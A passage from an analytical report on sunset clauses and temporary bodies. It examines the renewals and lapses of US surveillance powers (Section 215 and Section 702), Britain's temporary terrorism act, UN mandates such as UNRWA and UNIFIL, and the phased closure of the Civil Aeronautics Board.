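Congress has used something close to Lee's design for surveillance since October 2001, when it passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the 11 September attacks. Sixteen of the act's sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The two that kept an end date were the roving wiretap power, used to follow a suspect who changes phones, and Section 215, which let investigators obtain business records or "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism inquiry. A third power, covering the "lone wolf", a foreign terrorism suspect with no known link to a group, had the same end date.

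Congress moved the end date of Section 215 nine times between 2005 and 2019. Some extensions lasted four years, but one lasted five weeks and another about three months. Members disagreed about whether to change the law and could usually agree only to postpone the decision.

During this time the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was using Section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, with the approval of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress extended the section in 2010 and twice in 2011 without a public debate on the programme. The public learned about it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to journalists.

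The next end date was 1 June 2015. Three weeks earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled that Section 215 did not permit the bulk collection of phone records. Mitch McConnell, who led the Senate, wanted to extend the section unchanged but could not get the votes, and the powers lapsed. The following day the Senate passed the USA Freedom Act, which restored them but ended the bulk collection. If Section 215 had been permanent, McConnell could have prevented reform by doing nothing.

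The powers lapsed again on 15 March 2020, and this time Congress did not restore them. The House had passed an extension, and the Senate passed a different version in May by 80 votes to 16. Trump threatened a veto, the House cancelled its vote, and neither chamber returned to the bill.

The end date did remove powers, but investigators lost less than these votes suggest. The expired law still applied to any investigation begun, and any offence committed, before the deadline. An inquiry into a terrorist group can stay open for many years and take in new suspects, so this exception was broad. For new cases, investigators could replace much of what they had lost with grand jury subpoenas, ordinary surveillance warrants and an older records power limited to businesses such as hotels, car rental firms and storage companies. The Justice Department had said that it had never used the lone wolf power.

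### Section 702

The larger dispute concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under the original 1978 act, the government needs a court order for each target and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains how Congress came to relax this requirement. After the 2001 attacks, George W. Bush's administration intercepted some international communications without the court's approval. When this became public in 2005, the administration sought that approval but found individual orders too slow.

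In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a stopgap that expired after about six months. Section 702 replaced it in July 2008. The court approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies then choose their own targets, who must be foreigners believed to be outside the United States. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the news site anoni.net. The agencies also collect what Americans write or say to those targets. The FBI can search that material for an American's name or email address without a warrant, and most of the argument over Section 702 has been about these searches.

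| End date of Section 702 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Congress extended it for five years, unchanged |
| 31 December 2017 | Congress extended it by less than three weeks |
| 19 January 2018 | Congress extended it to the end of 2023, with new rules on searches |
| 31 December 2023 | Congress extended it to April 2024 in the annual defence act |
| 19 April 2024 | Congress extended it for two years, with many changes |
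| 20 April 2026 | Congress extended it by ten days |
| 30 April 2026 | Congress extended it to 12 June |
| 12 June 2026 | Congress did not extend it, and Section 702 ended |

The extensions got shorter as opposition grew. In 2024 a House amendment that would have required a warrant for searches of Americans' data failed on a 212 to 212 tie. By April 2026 supporters of a warrant could block a long extension. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes a middle-of-the-night stand-off that ended with the ten-day extension. Guariglia writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigned for the warrant.

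The renewal finally failed over an appointment more than over warrants. Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats who had supported Section 702 refused to extend it while he was in line for the job. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that a procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, with seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Trump announced a different nominee for the permanent post a few hours later, but the House had already left for a recess.

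This was the first time Section 702 had expired (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*). As in Texas in 2017, opponents threatened to block a must-pass renewal over a separate dispute. This time they carried out the threat, perhaps partly because the consequences were not immediate.

### What stopped on 12 June

Surveillance did not visibly stop when Section 702 ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order, authorisation or directive already issued stays in force until its own expiry date. The court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March, about a month before the April deadline, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, more than nine months after the law ended.

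Some members of Congress doubted that this would hold. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Roll Call that the theory had "never been tested in court". Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the committee, worried that companies would stop cooperating once they lost their protection from lawsuits.

The Congressional Research Service gives reasons to think the worry was exaggerated. The transition clause preserves the legal protection along with the directives, and the court can still hold a company in contempt. A very similar question came up in 2008, when a company resisted a directive issued before the Protect America Act expired. The court ruled that the directive was still binding and that the court could enforce it. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that people on all sides expected any challenge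 by the companies to fail.

Unlike a Texas agency in its final year, the agencies using Section 702 do not have to wind up their work and can keep adding targets. If Congress does nothing before March 2027, they will have to seek an order, based on probable cause, for each person they want to monitor through American companies. They could not do that for anywhere near 350,000 targets.

Even then, some of the work could move elsewhere. In June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to have the agencies find other ways to collect the same intelligence. If necessary, they wanted him to have an executive order drafted to authorise surveillance that would fill the gap. That would move the function from a law that Congress must renew to an order that the president alone controls.

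By November the government wanted to restore the law. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Himes and Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, were pushing to do so before newly elected members arrived in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects the new Democratic majority to be more likely to reform it. Both writers side with the critics, but the timing supports their reading.

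### Britain's temporary act

Britain tried a third arrangement, in which a minister proposed each renewal and Parliament had to approve it. On 21 November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, an attack attributed to the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act eight days later. The act banned the IRA, let police hold a suspect for up to seven days without charge if the home secretary agreed, and let the home secretary exclude people from Great Britain. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced it, called the powers draconian and unprecedented in peacetime.

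The act was to last six months unless Parliament approved an order extending it. Parliament did so, then passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, which had to be renewed every year. Members could accept or reject a renewal order but could not amend it, so anyone who objected to a single power had to vote against all of them. A government with a majority could expect to win. The Labour Party voted against renewal for more than a decade from 1983 and lost every time.

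The annual votes did little to limit the most disputed power, detention for seven days. In *Brogan v. United Kingdom* (1988) the European Court of Human Rights found that even the shortest detention in the case, a little over four days, was too long without an appearance before a judge. In response, the government opted out of the relevant part of the human rights convention, and Parliament went on renewing the act. Exclusion orders did end through the renewal process, when a new Labour government let the power lapse in 1998.

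The Terrorism Act 2000 replaced the temporary law with a permanent one. The Northern Ireland peace agreement was two years old by then, so the original reason for the powers was fading, but the government argued that it also needed them against other kinds of terrorism. An independent reviewer still reports on the law each year, but the law has no end date. Georgia and Kansas also kept reviews of their agencies after dropping the end dates.

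A later British power shows that annual renewal can work. In 2006 Parliament raised the maximum detention before charge in terrorism cases from 14 days to 28, but the higher limit had to be renewed every year. In January 2011 a new coalition government let it lapse, and the limit fell back to 14 days. The end date made this easy because ministers only had to do nothing. It still took a change of government, which Lewis found also puts American agencies at risk.

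### Do end dates entrench powers?

Critics of temporary security laws argue that the end date makes a power last longer. Doubtful legislators will agree to a power for four years when they would have refused to make it permanent. By the time it is due to expire, agencies have built their work around it, and any member who votes against renewal risks being blamed for the next attack. The people harmed by the power often do not know that their messages were searched, so they cannot organise as licence holders do before a sunset hearing. After a few renewals, the legislature tires of the process and makes the power permanent.

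Good evidence supports the later part of this argument. Congress made 14 of the 16 temporary Patriot Act sections permanent at the first opportunity, and Britain made its temporary act permanent after 26 years.

It is much harder to show that these laws needed end dates to pass. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, insisted on one for the Patriot Act. But the Senate had already passed its own version without one, by 96 votes to 1, and the British act passed in days. In the weeks after an attack, a legislature will probably pass a permanent law as readily as a temporary one, in which case critics give up nothing in exchange for the end date.

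The Protect America Act fits the critics' case better. It passed the House in August 2007, with no new attack to prompt it, by only 227 votes to 183, and its early end date may have won over some doubters. Its successor passed by 293 to 129 the following summer, but it gave the court a larger role, so the extra votes may reflect a better law rather than a House that had got used to the power.

Defenders of end dates reply that each deadline has forced the government to reveal something or give something up. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has generally used renewals of Section 702 to amend it. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* puts the number of reforms in the 2024 renewal at more than 50. The renewal required training and approval for FBI searches that use Americans' names and banned the collection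 of messages that merely mention a target.

By the FBI's count, these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. They rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413, which the intelligence director's office described as a slight increase. The new law can't explain the whole fall, because the number had already halved by 2023. However, the FBI knew that year that Section 702 was about to expire. Goitein (2026), in testimony from the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says the FBI has not tracked all of its searches and the true number may be much higher.

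The 2024 renewal also widened the power. Agencies may now use Section 702 to gather intelligence on the international drug trade, and they can demand help from almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. Goitein calls the range of companies covered "dizzying". As with sunset bills in Texas, legislators can add new powers to a renewal bill that everyone expects to pass as easily as they can add safeguards.

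The record on disclosure is weaker than the defenders suggest. In 2023, with the end date approaching, the public learned from official documents that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, lists protesters, journalists, members of Congress and donors to a congressional campaign among the people searched for. This disclosure changed the debate, but the two largest revelations came from the press in 2005 and a leak in 2013. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* suggests that 2013 was probably the last time the national media gave these powers much attention.

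In 2026 the deadline did not even lead the government to publish the court order on which the continued collection depends. Cotton and Warner asked the government in April to publish the March order within 15 days. The government had apparently not done so by 22 June, and the order was still secret in early December.

Even so, the surveillance deadlines have given opponents a chance to win concessions, which the annual emergency notice does not. The USA Freedom Act and the 2024 restrictions on the FBI both came at deadlines, when supporters of the powers needed votes. A president needs no votes to renew an emergency and so has no reason to make concessions.

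That advantage depends on members being able to vote on the power by itself. On 12 November more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress not to add Section 702 to the annual defence bill when a small committee settles the final text. If it were added, members would have to accept the surveillance power or vote against the whole bill, which has to pass. As of 18 November the committee had not decided.

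## United Nations missions and agencies set up as temporary

How hard it is to renew a temporary United Nations body depends on which part of the organisation created it. The Security Council can renew a peacekeeping mission only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the renewal, so opponents have the same advantage as opponents of Section 702 in Congress. The General Assembly can renew a relief agency even if the most powerful governments vote against it. Both are harder than renewing an American national emergency, which takes only the president's signature each year.

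### Who can end a mandate

The Security Council usually gives a peacekeeping mission a mandate of six or twelve months. The mission closes when the mandate expires unless the Council passes a new resolution. That takes the votes of nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can end the mission by vetoing the resolution.

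If a mission's mandate has no end date, a veto can keep the mission going, because closing it takes a Security Council resolution that any permanent member can block. The lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto".

In 1999 the Security Council created its mission in Kosovo for an initial 12 months, after which the mission would continue unless the Council decided otherwise. Kosovo declared independence in 2008 with the support of the United States, Britain and France but not Russia, and the mission was still there in 2025. Two older observer missions, in the Middle East since 1948 and in Kashmir since 1949, also have no end date. India has argued since 1972 that the Kashmir mission no longer has a purpose, but the UN holds that only the Council can end it.

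Permanent members have sometimes used a veto to close a mission. In February 1999 China vetoed the renewal of a force guarding Macedonia against the wars in the rest of Yugoslavia. China said the region had become stable, but Macedonia had recognised Taiwan a few weeks earlier. In June 2009 Russia vetoed the renewal of a mission that had monitored a ceasefire in the Georgian region of Abkhazia since 1993. Russia had recognised Abkhazia as an independent state the year before.

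A host government can also force a mission out, because peacekeepers normally need its consent. In June 2023 Mali told the UN to withdraw a mission of about 13,000 troops. The Council ended the mandate within weeks, and the mission closed that December.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, so an agency that most governments support is safe when its end date arrives. The Assembly can also remove the date. It set up the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, for three years from January 1951, then renewed it for five years at a time. In 2003 it removed the time limit and let UNHCR continue until the refugee problem is solved.

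### The relief agency for Palestine refugees

The 1948 war over the creation of Israel left about 750,000 Palestinians as refugees. On 8 December 1949 the UN General Assembly created the UN Relief and Works Agency for Palestine Refugees in the Near East (UNRWA) to support them. The founding resolution, *Assistance to Palestine Refugees*, put the cost at $33.7 million for 1950, with $20.2 million for direct relief and the rest for public works that would employ refugees. A further $21.2 million would pay for works in the first half of 1951.

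The resolution set no end date for UNRWA, but it required direct relief to stop by 31 December 1950 unless the Assembly decided otherwise. It also required UNRWA to consult governments in the region about what they would do once international funding ended.

In a follow-up resolution, the General Assembly instead provided more relief for refugees who had not yet found a place in the region's economy, and called for them to find one "either by repatriation or resettlement" before the aid ended. Neither happened on a scale that would have let UNRWA close. Israel would not take most of the refugees back, and apart from Jordan, Arab governments mostly did not make them citizens.

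By 2023 UNRWA had registered about 5.9 million refugees, because children inherit the status from their fathers. It had about 30,000 staff, nearly all of them Palestinian refugees, and its main work had become running schools and clinics. It was spending more than $1 billion a year, up from roughly $450 million in today's money in 1950.

The Assembly has kept extending the mandate, usually by three years at a time. The latest extension, adopted on 5 December 2025, runs to 30 June 2029. It passed by 151 votes to 10, with 14 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 40 Fourth Committee (Special Political and Decolonization) Texts*. Israel and the United States voted against it.

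A lack of money threatens UNRWA more than its end date does. Most of its income comes from voluntary contributions, as the founding resolution intended, so a government can vote to renew UNRWA without paying anything towards it. The UN's regular budget, which all members must pay into, covers only a small part of the cost. For 2025, the United Nations (2024) requested an extra sum of less than $5 million from that budget for UNRWA, to fund 29 posts. The United States, long the largest donor, stopped its funding in January 2024 after Israel accused some UNRWA staff of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The UN later dismissed nine of them. An Israeli law banning UNRWA from working on Israeli territory took effect in January 2025.

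In 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres commissioned a review of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, from Ian Martin, a former UN official. The United Nations' *UNRWA Strategic Assessment* (2025) describes the agency as a temporary measure until there is a just and lasting solution for the refugees. Reuters' *UN chief outlines four options for embattled Palestinian relief agency UNRWA* (2025) lists Martin's options. Governments could do nothing and risk UNRWA's collapse, cut its services, give it an executive board, or hand its services to the host governments and the Palestinian Authority while UNRWA kept its role in protecting refugees' rights.

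The last option comes closest to a closure with transfer, and it would leave the work to the host governments. That December, a delegate from one host country told the United Nations that he was unhappy with the proposal because his country and its neighbours already carried most of the burden.

### The interim force in Lebanon

The Council created the United Nations Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) in March 1978, after Israel invaded southern Lebanon to fight Palestinian militants. Its first mandate was for six months. The force had to confirm that Israel had withdrawn, restore peace and help the Lebanese government regain control of the area. Israel invaded again in 1982 and did not leave until 2000.

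Once the Israeli army had left, the Council cut UNIFIL to about 2,000 troops but kept the force because the Lebanese government still did not control the south, where Hezbollah, an Iran-backed militant group, had established itself. After Israel and Hezbollah fought a war in 2006, the Council raised the limit to 15,000 troops and assigned UNIFIL to monitor the ceasefire. It then renewed the mandate every August.

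By August 2025 the United States wanted to end the force, and Lebanon wanted it to stay. On 28 August, three days before the mandate expired, the Council voted unanimously to extend the mandate one last time, to 31 December 2026, and gave the force a year after that to withdraw. ABC News' *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Council as giving in to American and Israeli demands.

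The end date gave the United States its bargaining power. If the Council had passed nothing, UNIFIL would have ended that month, so the members who wanted to keep it settled for 16 more months. Under an open-ended mandate like Kosovo's, the United States would have needed a resolution to close the force, and France, China or Russia could have vetoed it.

The Lebanese army was meant to take over security in the south. Then another war between Israel and Hezbollah began in March 2026, and Israel now occupies large parts of southern Lebanon. An agreement for Israel to withdraw in return for Hezbollah's disarmament has stalled.

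The Security Council has nevertheless kept UNIFIL's end date. Kossaify (2026), in *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*, reported on 20 November that Council members supported the force but had not agreed on a replacement. France, the United States, Lebanon and Israel had competing proposals, according to Ya Libnan's *UN peacekeepers to exit Lebanon after nearly 50 years, watch* (2026). On 3 December, NEWSru.co.il's *31 декабря мандат миротворческой миссии UNIFIL истекает, и она покинет Ливан* (2026) still gave 31 December as the day the force must stop its main activity.

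UNIFIL's 7,500 peacekeepers will start to leave on 1 January 2027. During the withdrawal year, the force can protect its own people and, where it can, nearby civilians, but it will no longer monitor the ceasefire. A Texas agency, by contrast, keeps its full powers in its last year. About 11,000 people live in a few mostly Christian villages inside the occupied area, and ABC News reports that they depend on UNIFIL's convoys to reach the rest of Lebanon.

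The UN's peacekeeping chief said in September that the UN would keep a role in Lebanon (Kossaify, 2026, *UN committed to role in Lebanon despite end of UNIFIL*). Unless the Council agrees on what that role is, UNIFIL will be a rare case of a large body closing on its end date with its task unfinished and no successor ready.

### The Yugoslavia tribunal and its residual body

The UN Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in May 1993, during the war in Bosnia, to try people accused of war crimes. The tribunal had no fixed end date. In 2003 the Council endorsed a timetable for closing it. Prosecutors would finish their investigations by the end of 2004, judges would finish trials, apart from appeals, by 2008, and all work would end in 2010.

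The tribunal met the first of these deadlines and missed the last by seven years, partly because it was still waiting for suspects. Ratko Mladić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb army, evaded arrest until 2011. The judges convicted him in November 2017, and the tribunal closed on 31 December, having accounted for all 161 people it had charged. The deadline for new charges probably mattered more than the missed date for the last judgment, because prosecutors could not add cases after 2004.

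Some duties had to continue after the last trial. People the tribunal had convicted were still in prison, witnesses still needed protection, and national prosecutors still wanted evidence from its archives. In December 2010 the Council created the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals to take over these duties and those of a similar tribunal for Rwanda. The resolution called for a "small, temporary and efficient structure".

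The Mechanism began work in July 2012 with a first term of four years. Since then the Council has had to review it every two years, and it continues for another two after each review unless the Council decides otherwise, so it has no end date. Russia, which has long criticised the tribunal, closed the mission in Georgia by itself but cannot close the Mechanism that way. The June 2024 review extended the Mechanism to 30 June 2026, and the Council asked for options for moving its remaining functions elsewhere. By default the next period runs to 30 June 2028.

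The Mechanism is at least smaller than the Yugoslavia tribunal was. At its busiest, the tribunal had more than 1,000 staff and cost about $170 million a year. The Mechanism's 2024 budget was about $65 million, which also covered work left over from the Rwanda tribunal. It delivered its last major judgment on the Yugoslav wars in 2023, so its remaining work is mostly supervising sentences, protecting witnesses and keeping records.

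### How often missions and organisations end

UNIFIL is unusually old for a UN peacekeeping mission. The UN launched 71 peacekeeping missions between 1948 and 2017. The UN's *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) counts 11 in operation in 2024, so 60 had closed. Half of all missions closed within about three years.

| Missions begun | Number | Closed within five years | Closed later | Running in 2024 |
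|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1987 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 1988–1999 | 40 | 31 | 7 | 2 |
| 2000–2017 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

By the end of 2024, the 71 missions had run for a combined total of about 670 years, and 60 had closed. This gives a hazard rate of about 9% a year, more than twice the 3.8% that Lewis found for American federal agencies. However, the Council often closes one mission and opens another in the same country. Angola had four in a row between 1989 and 1999, and Haiti has had six since 1993. At least 15 of the 60 closures were followed by a replacement mission. Excluding those, the rate is below 7%.

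Short mandates may explain part of the high rate, but missions also close because wars end. Of the five missions from before 1988 that were still running in 2024, two had no end date, and the other three, in Cyprus, the Golan Heights and Lebanon, had been renewed dozens of times. The Council first sent troops to Cyprus in 1964 for three months.

International organisations in general are harder to count, because many stop working without closing. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 organisations that promote trade among their members, using records from 1948 to 2013. She classed an organisation as dead in any year when the standard directory omitted it or listed it as inactive. For the rest she used a gravity model, which predicts trade between countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. An organisation was alive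 if its members traded at least as much as predicted, and a "zombie" if they traded less.

About 52% were alive, 10% were dead and nearly 38% were zombies. These shares appear to count each organisation once for every year, so they describe a typical year, not the proportion of organisations that ever die. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2020) covers a much wider set and finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have ended. In *What Kills International Organizations?* (2021), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identifies outside shocks as a leading cause.

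Organisations that Gray classes as zombies can still be useful. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade after 1975, but in 1990 it turned to security and built a respected peacekeeping operation. Judged only by its trade figures, it could still look like a zombie. Gray repeated her analysis with a measure of work outside an organisation's original mission, and the results hardly changed.

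The UN's 2025 review covered mandates in a broader sense, meaning any instruction from member states to the organisation. Nearly 4,000 documents containing such instructions support its current budgets, and more than 85% of them have no provision for review or termination. A chart in the review labels these as lacking sunset clauses, which is slightly misleading because some of the remaining documents provide only for review. The share with an end date must therefore be below 15%. Most of the documents contain requests for reports, meetings or programmes and do not create a body.

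The review also counted the committees and other forums that the UN's main organs set up and its Secretariat serves. Governments closed more than 50 in about a decade but created more than 60, leaving over 240. A little over 2% closed each year, well below the rate for peacekeeping missions.

Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025) reports that Guterres told the Assembly that "effective reviews are the exception, not the rule". A 2006 attempt to review old mandates one by one became unmanageable. The 2025 review instead proposed changing how governments write mandates, including adding expiry clauses to new resolutions.

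The General Assembly adopted a resolution on mandates on 31 March 2026, according to IISD's *UNGA strengthens mandate creation, implementation and review* (2026). The text, which appears on Felix Dodds's blog as *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (2026), commits governments to include review clauses in new mandates, but "mandate retirement clauses" only "as appropriate". Inter Press Service's *UN80* (2026) reported that a formal working group was due to start on 1 May to develop stronger review clauses and look at existing mandates.

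In a joint submission in February, the Geneva human rights organisation ISHR and other groups asked governments to protect human rights mandates from "arbitrary or standardised sunset provisions" (ISHR, 2026). They have some reason to worry, because some governments become hostile to a mandate that investigates them for abuses, and an end date gives those governments a regular chance to stop it.

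### Does the body last, or the problem?

There are two common explanations for why governments keep renewing a temporary body. One is that its staff want to keep their jobs and find new tasks for it, while governments renew it out of habit. The other is that the problem it was created to address still exists.

UNRWA's critics favour the first explanation. They say its staff, most of them refugees, have a reason to keep it going, and that it enlarges the refugee problem by registering each new generation. Its defenders reply that only a political settlement, which UNRWA has no power to make, can end the refugees' situation. They add that UNHCR also counts refugees' children as refugees when an exile lasts for generations.

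The age of an agency and the number of renewals fit both explanations. So does the review's finding that more than half of the Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects since 2010 were at least 80% identical to the previous version. The review suggests that "inertia" may explain some renewals, but a dispute that has not changed in ten years would also lead to the same text every year.

Cases where the problem ended are better evidence. The UN mission in Namibia ran for a year, overseeing the country's transition to independence in 1989 and 1990, and then closed. In December 1950, a year after it created UNRWA, the Assembly set up an agency to rebuild South Korea, and that agency finished its work in 1958. If bodies survived mainly by their own efforts, these two would probably have lasted longer.

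The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation is a contrasting case. The United States created it in 1948 to run the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe. By the late 1950s the aid had ended, and governments still met but decided little. In 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with new members and a broader economic role. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, treats this as a successful change of purpose. The first explanation also predicts this change, although the member governments, not only the staff, chose the new purpose.

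A second kind of evidence is whether a body shrinks as its problem does. The Council cut UNIFIL after Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000 and enlarged it after the war of 2006, and the tribunal's successor has a much smaller budget than the tribunal had. UNRWA is harder to judge this way, because the number of people it serves depends partly on its own rules for who counts as a refugee. One could instead check whether its spending rises and falls with the number of services that refugees cannot get from a host government.

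Host governments with an interest in renewal can also keep a body going, even if its staff do not lobby for it and it is not helping to solve the original problem. Lebanon as well as the UN wanted UNIFIL to stay, and UNRWA's hosts would have to pay for its schools if it closed.

Gray suggests asking what is holding an organisation back. If its members will not authorise any action, new staff or a new structure will not help. If they want action but the organisation lacks the people to carry it out, more resources might help. She also says that a body that does little can be worth keeping, because it preserves a legal basis and a meeting place that governments may need later. Her 2018 study found that organisations with more independent officials, and with headquarters in cities where good staff would want to live, were more often alive and less often zombies. This counts against explanations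 that simply blame self-serving officials, but it is a correlation, and governments may give more independence to organisations that already work.

A body can also prolong the problem it was set up to address. Some critics of the Cyprus mission argue that by keeping the island quiet, it lets both sides put off a settlement. If so, the lack of a settlement does not show that renewal is justified. Comparing similar disputes with and without peacekeepers would help test this, but the Security Council tends to send peacekeepers to the hardest disputes, so the missions would look less effective than they are.

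The most direct evidence comes from what happens when a body leaves while the problem it was set up to handle remains. In May 1967 Egypt ordered out the UN force that had stood between its army and Israel's for ten years, and war began less than three weeks later. But Egypt expelled the force because it was already preparing for a confrontation, so the war might have come anyway. Southern Lebanon will be another case from January. UNIFIL, the UN force there, did not prevent the wars of 2024 and 2026, so fighting after it leaves would prove little. A clearer sign would be whether the villages that depend on its convoys still get supplies, and whether any government offers to run those convoys itself.

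## Bodies that closed on schedule: the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Resolution Trust Corporation and DOGE

Three American bodies closed in easier conditions than UNIFIL faces in Lebanon. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided where airlines could fly and what they could charge, closed at the start of 1985. The Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold the assets of failed savings banks, closed in 1995, a year before its original end date. The temporary organisation behind the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Donald Trump's campaign to cut federal spending and staff, ended on 4 July 2026 as planned. In each case some of the work continued elsewhere, but how much continued and who controlled it varied widely.

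### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 an American airline needed federal approval to open a route between states and to set its fares. The Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new airline to the group of big national carriers in four decades. By the mid-1970s many economists, and politicians in both parties, thought this protected the airlines at the passengers' expense. In 1977 Jimmy Carter appointed one of those economists, Alfred Kahn, to chair the Board, and it began to approve discount fares and new routes under the powers it already had.

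Most of the large airlines had opposed deregulation because the Board kept competitors out. Once the Board stopped protecting them, they had less reason to defend it, and some changed sides before Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The act set the Board to close on 1 January 1985 unless Congress decided otherwise. It also set earlier end dates for the Board's most important powers, as GAO's *The Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980) describes.

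| Power | Date | What the 1978 act planned |
|---|---|---|
| Most control of domestic routes | 31 December 1981 | Expires |
| Control of domestic fares | 1 January 1983 | Expires |
| Domestic mergers | 1 January 1983 | Moves to the Justice Department |
| Subsidies for flights to small towns | 1 January 1985 | Moves to the Transportation Department |
| International air services | 1 January 1985 | Moves to the Transportation Department |
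| Agreements between airlines | 1 January 1985 | Moves to the Justice Department |
| Domestic mail rates | 1 January 1985 | Moves to the Postal Service |
| Most passenger protections | No separate date | Nothing |

In October 1979 the Board set up six task forces to plan its own closure. Five dealt with the functions that would or might move elsewhere, and the sixth with abolishing the route and fare work. The task forces concentrated on staff, working out how many people did each job and which agency would take them. The GAO complained that nobody was checking which laws would be left with no one to administer them.

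For example, the Board enforced the rules on airline credit cards and on airlines lending to political candidates, and the 1978 act mentioned neither. The Federal Trade Commission was the obvious agency to take over most of the consumer work, but the law barred it from regulating airlines, so Congress would have to amend that law too.

The overbooking rules were at risk even sooner. The Board required airlines to state in their tariffs, the official lists of fares and conditions, how they would choose which passengers to leave behind and what they would pay them. Its power to require tariffs ended with its control of fares, so the overbooking rules would lapse two years before the Board closed unless it rewrote them as an ordinary regulation.

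The gap in the 1978 act remained in March 1984, when GAO's *The Future of the Civil Aeronautics Board's Consumer Protection Functions* (1984) reported to Congress that the act neither kept the passenger rules nor transferred them to another agency. Airlines, state officials and consumer groups generally agreed that Congress should legislate. On 4 October, 88 days before the Board's last day, Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984, which ended some of the remaining functions and moved others to the Transportation Department. The department still requires airlines to compensate passengers they bump.

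Some of the Board's functions continued long after it closed. Congress had meant the small-town subsidies to last ten years, but it extended them and then removed the end date in the 1990s, and the Transportation Department was still paying them more than 40 years after the 1978 act. The power to decide on airline mergers went to the Transportation Department until the end of 1988, instead of to the Justice Department as first planned. In 1986 the Transportation Department approved two mergers that the Justice Department had opposed.

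### Did the stages matter more than the date?

The end dates probably did make a difference to the Board's powers over routes and fares, which were the main reason it existed and which ended well before 1985. In July 1981 *The Changing Airline Industry* (1981), testimony from the GAO, said it was still too early to judge whether deregulation had succeeded. The route powers expired less than six months later anyway, because Congress did not have to reach a verdict first. By the time Braniff, one of the big carriers, collapsed in May 1982, anyone who wanted to protect airlines from competition on routes needed a new law to restore the Board's control, and keeping the Board open past 1985 would not have been enough.

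Ending powers one at a time can also break up the coalition behind a body. Suppose that the Flood Recovery Board, the invented board from earlier sections, both pays grants and licenses builders. In a legislature of 100, 30 members want to keep the grants and another 25 want to keep the licensing. If both powers end on the same day, the two groups can pass a single renewal bill with 55 votes. If the licensing ends two years earlier, its 25 supporters need votes from the other group and can offer only a promise to support the grants later. If that offer fails, the licensing lapses, and the 30 who want the grants no longer have a group to trade votes with.

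But the stages were themselves end dates, since each power lapsed on a set day unless Congress acted. The Board's history is therefore evidence for using several small sunset provisions instead of one large one, and it doesn't show that a phase-out works without deadlines. The last date also mattered, because without it the Board could have carried on as a small agency for subsidies and foreign routes, and Congress would have had no particular reason to settle the passenger rules in 1984.

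We cannot tell from this one case whether the Board closed on time because it lost its powers in stages or because the politics favoured closing it. The Board's own chairman had favoured deregulation, and fares had begun to fall before the act passed. Congress might have let the Board close in 1985 even with all its powers intact, although the airlines would then have had six years to organise against the closure.

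### The Resolution Trust Corporation

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and mainly financed homes. Hundreds of them became insolvent in the 1980s, and their failures exhausted the federal fund that insured their deposits. In August 1989 Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) to close or sell the failed thrifts, pay their depositors and sell the remaining assets, which ranged from mortgages to golf resorts.

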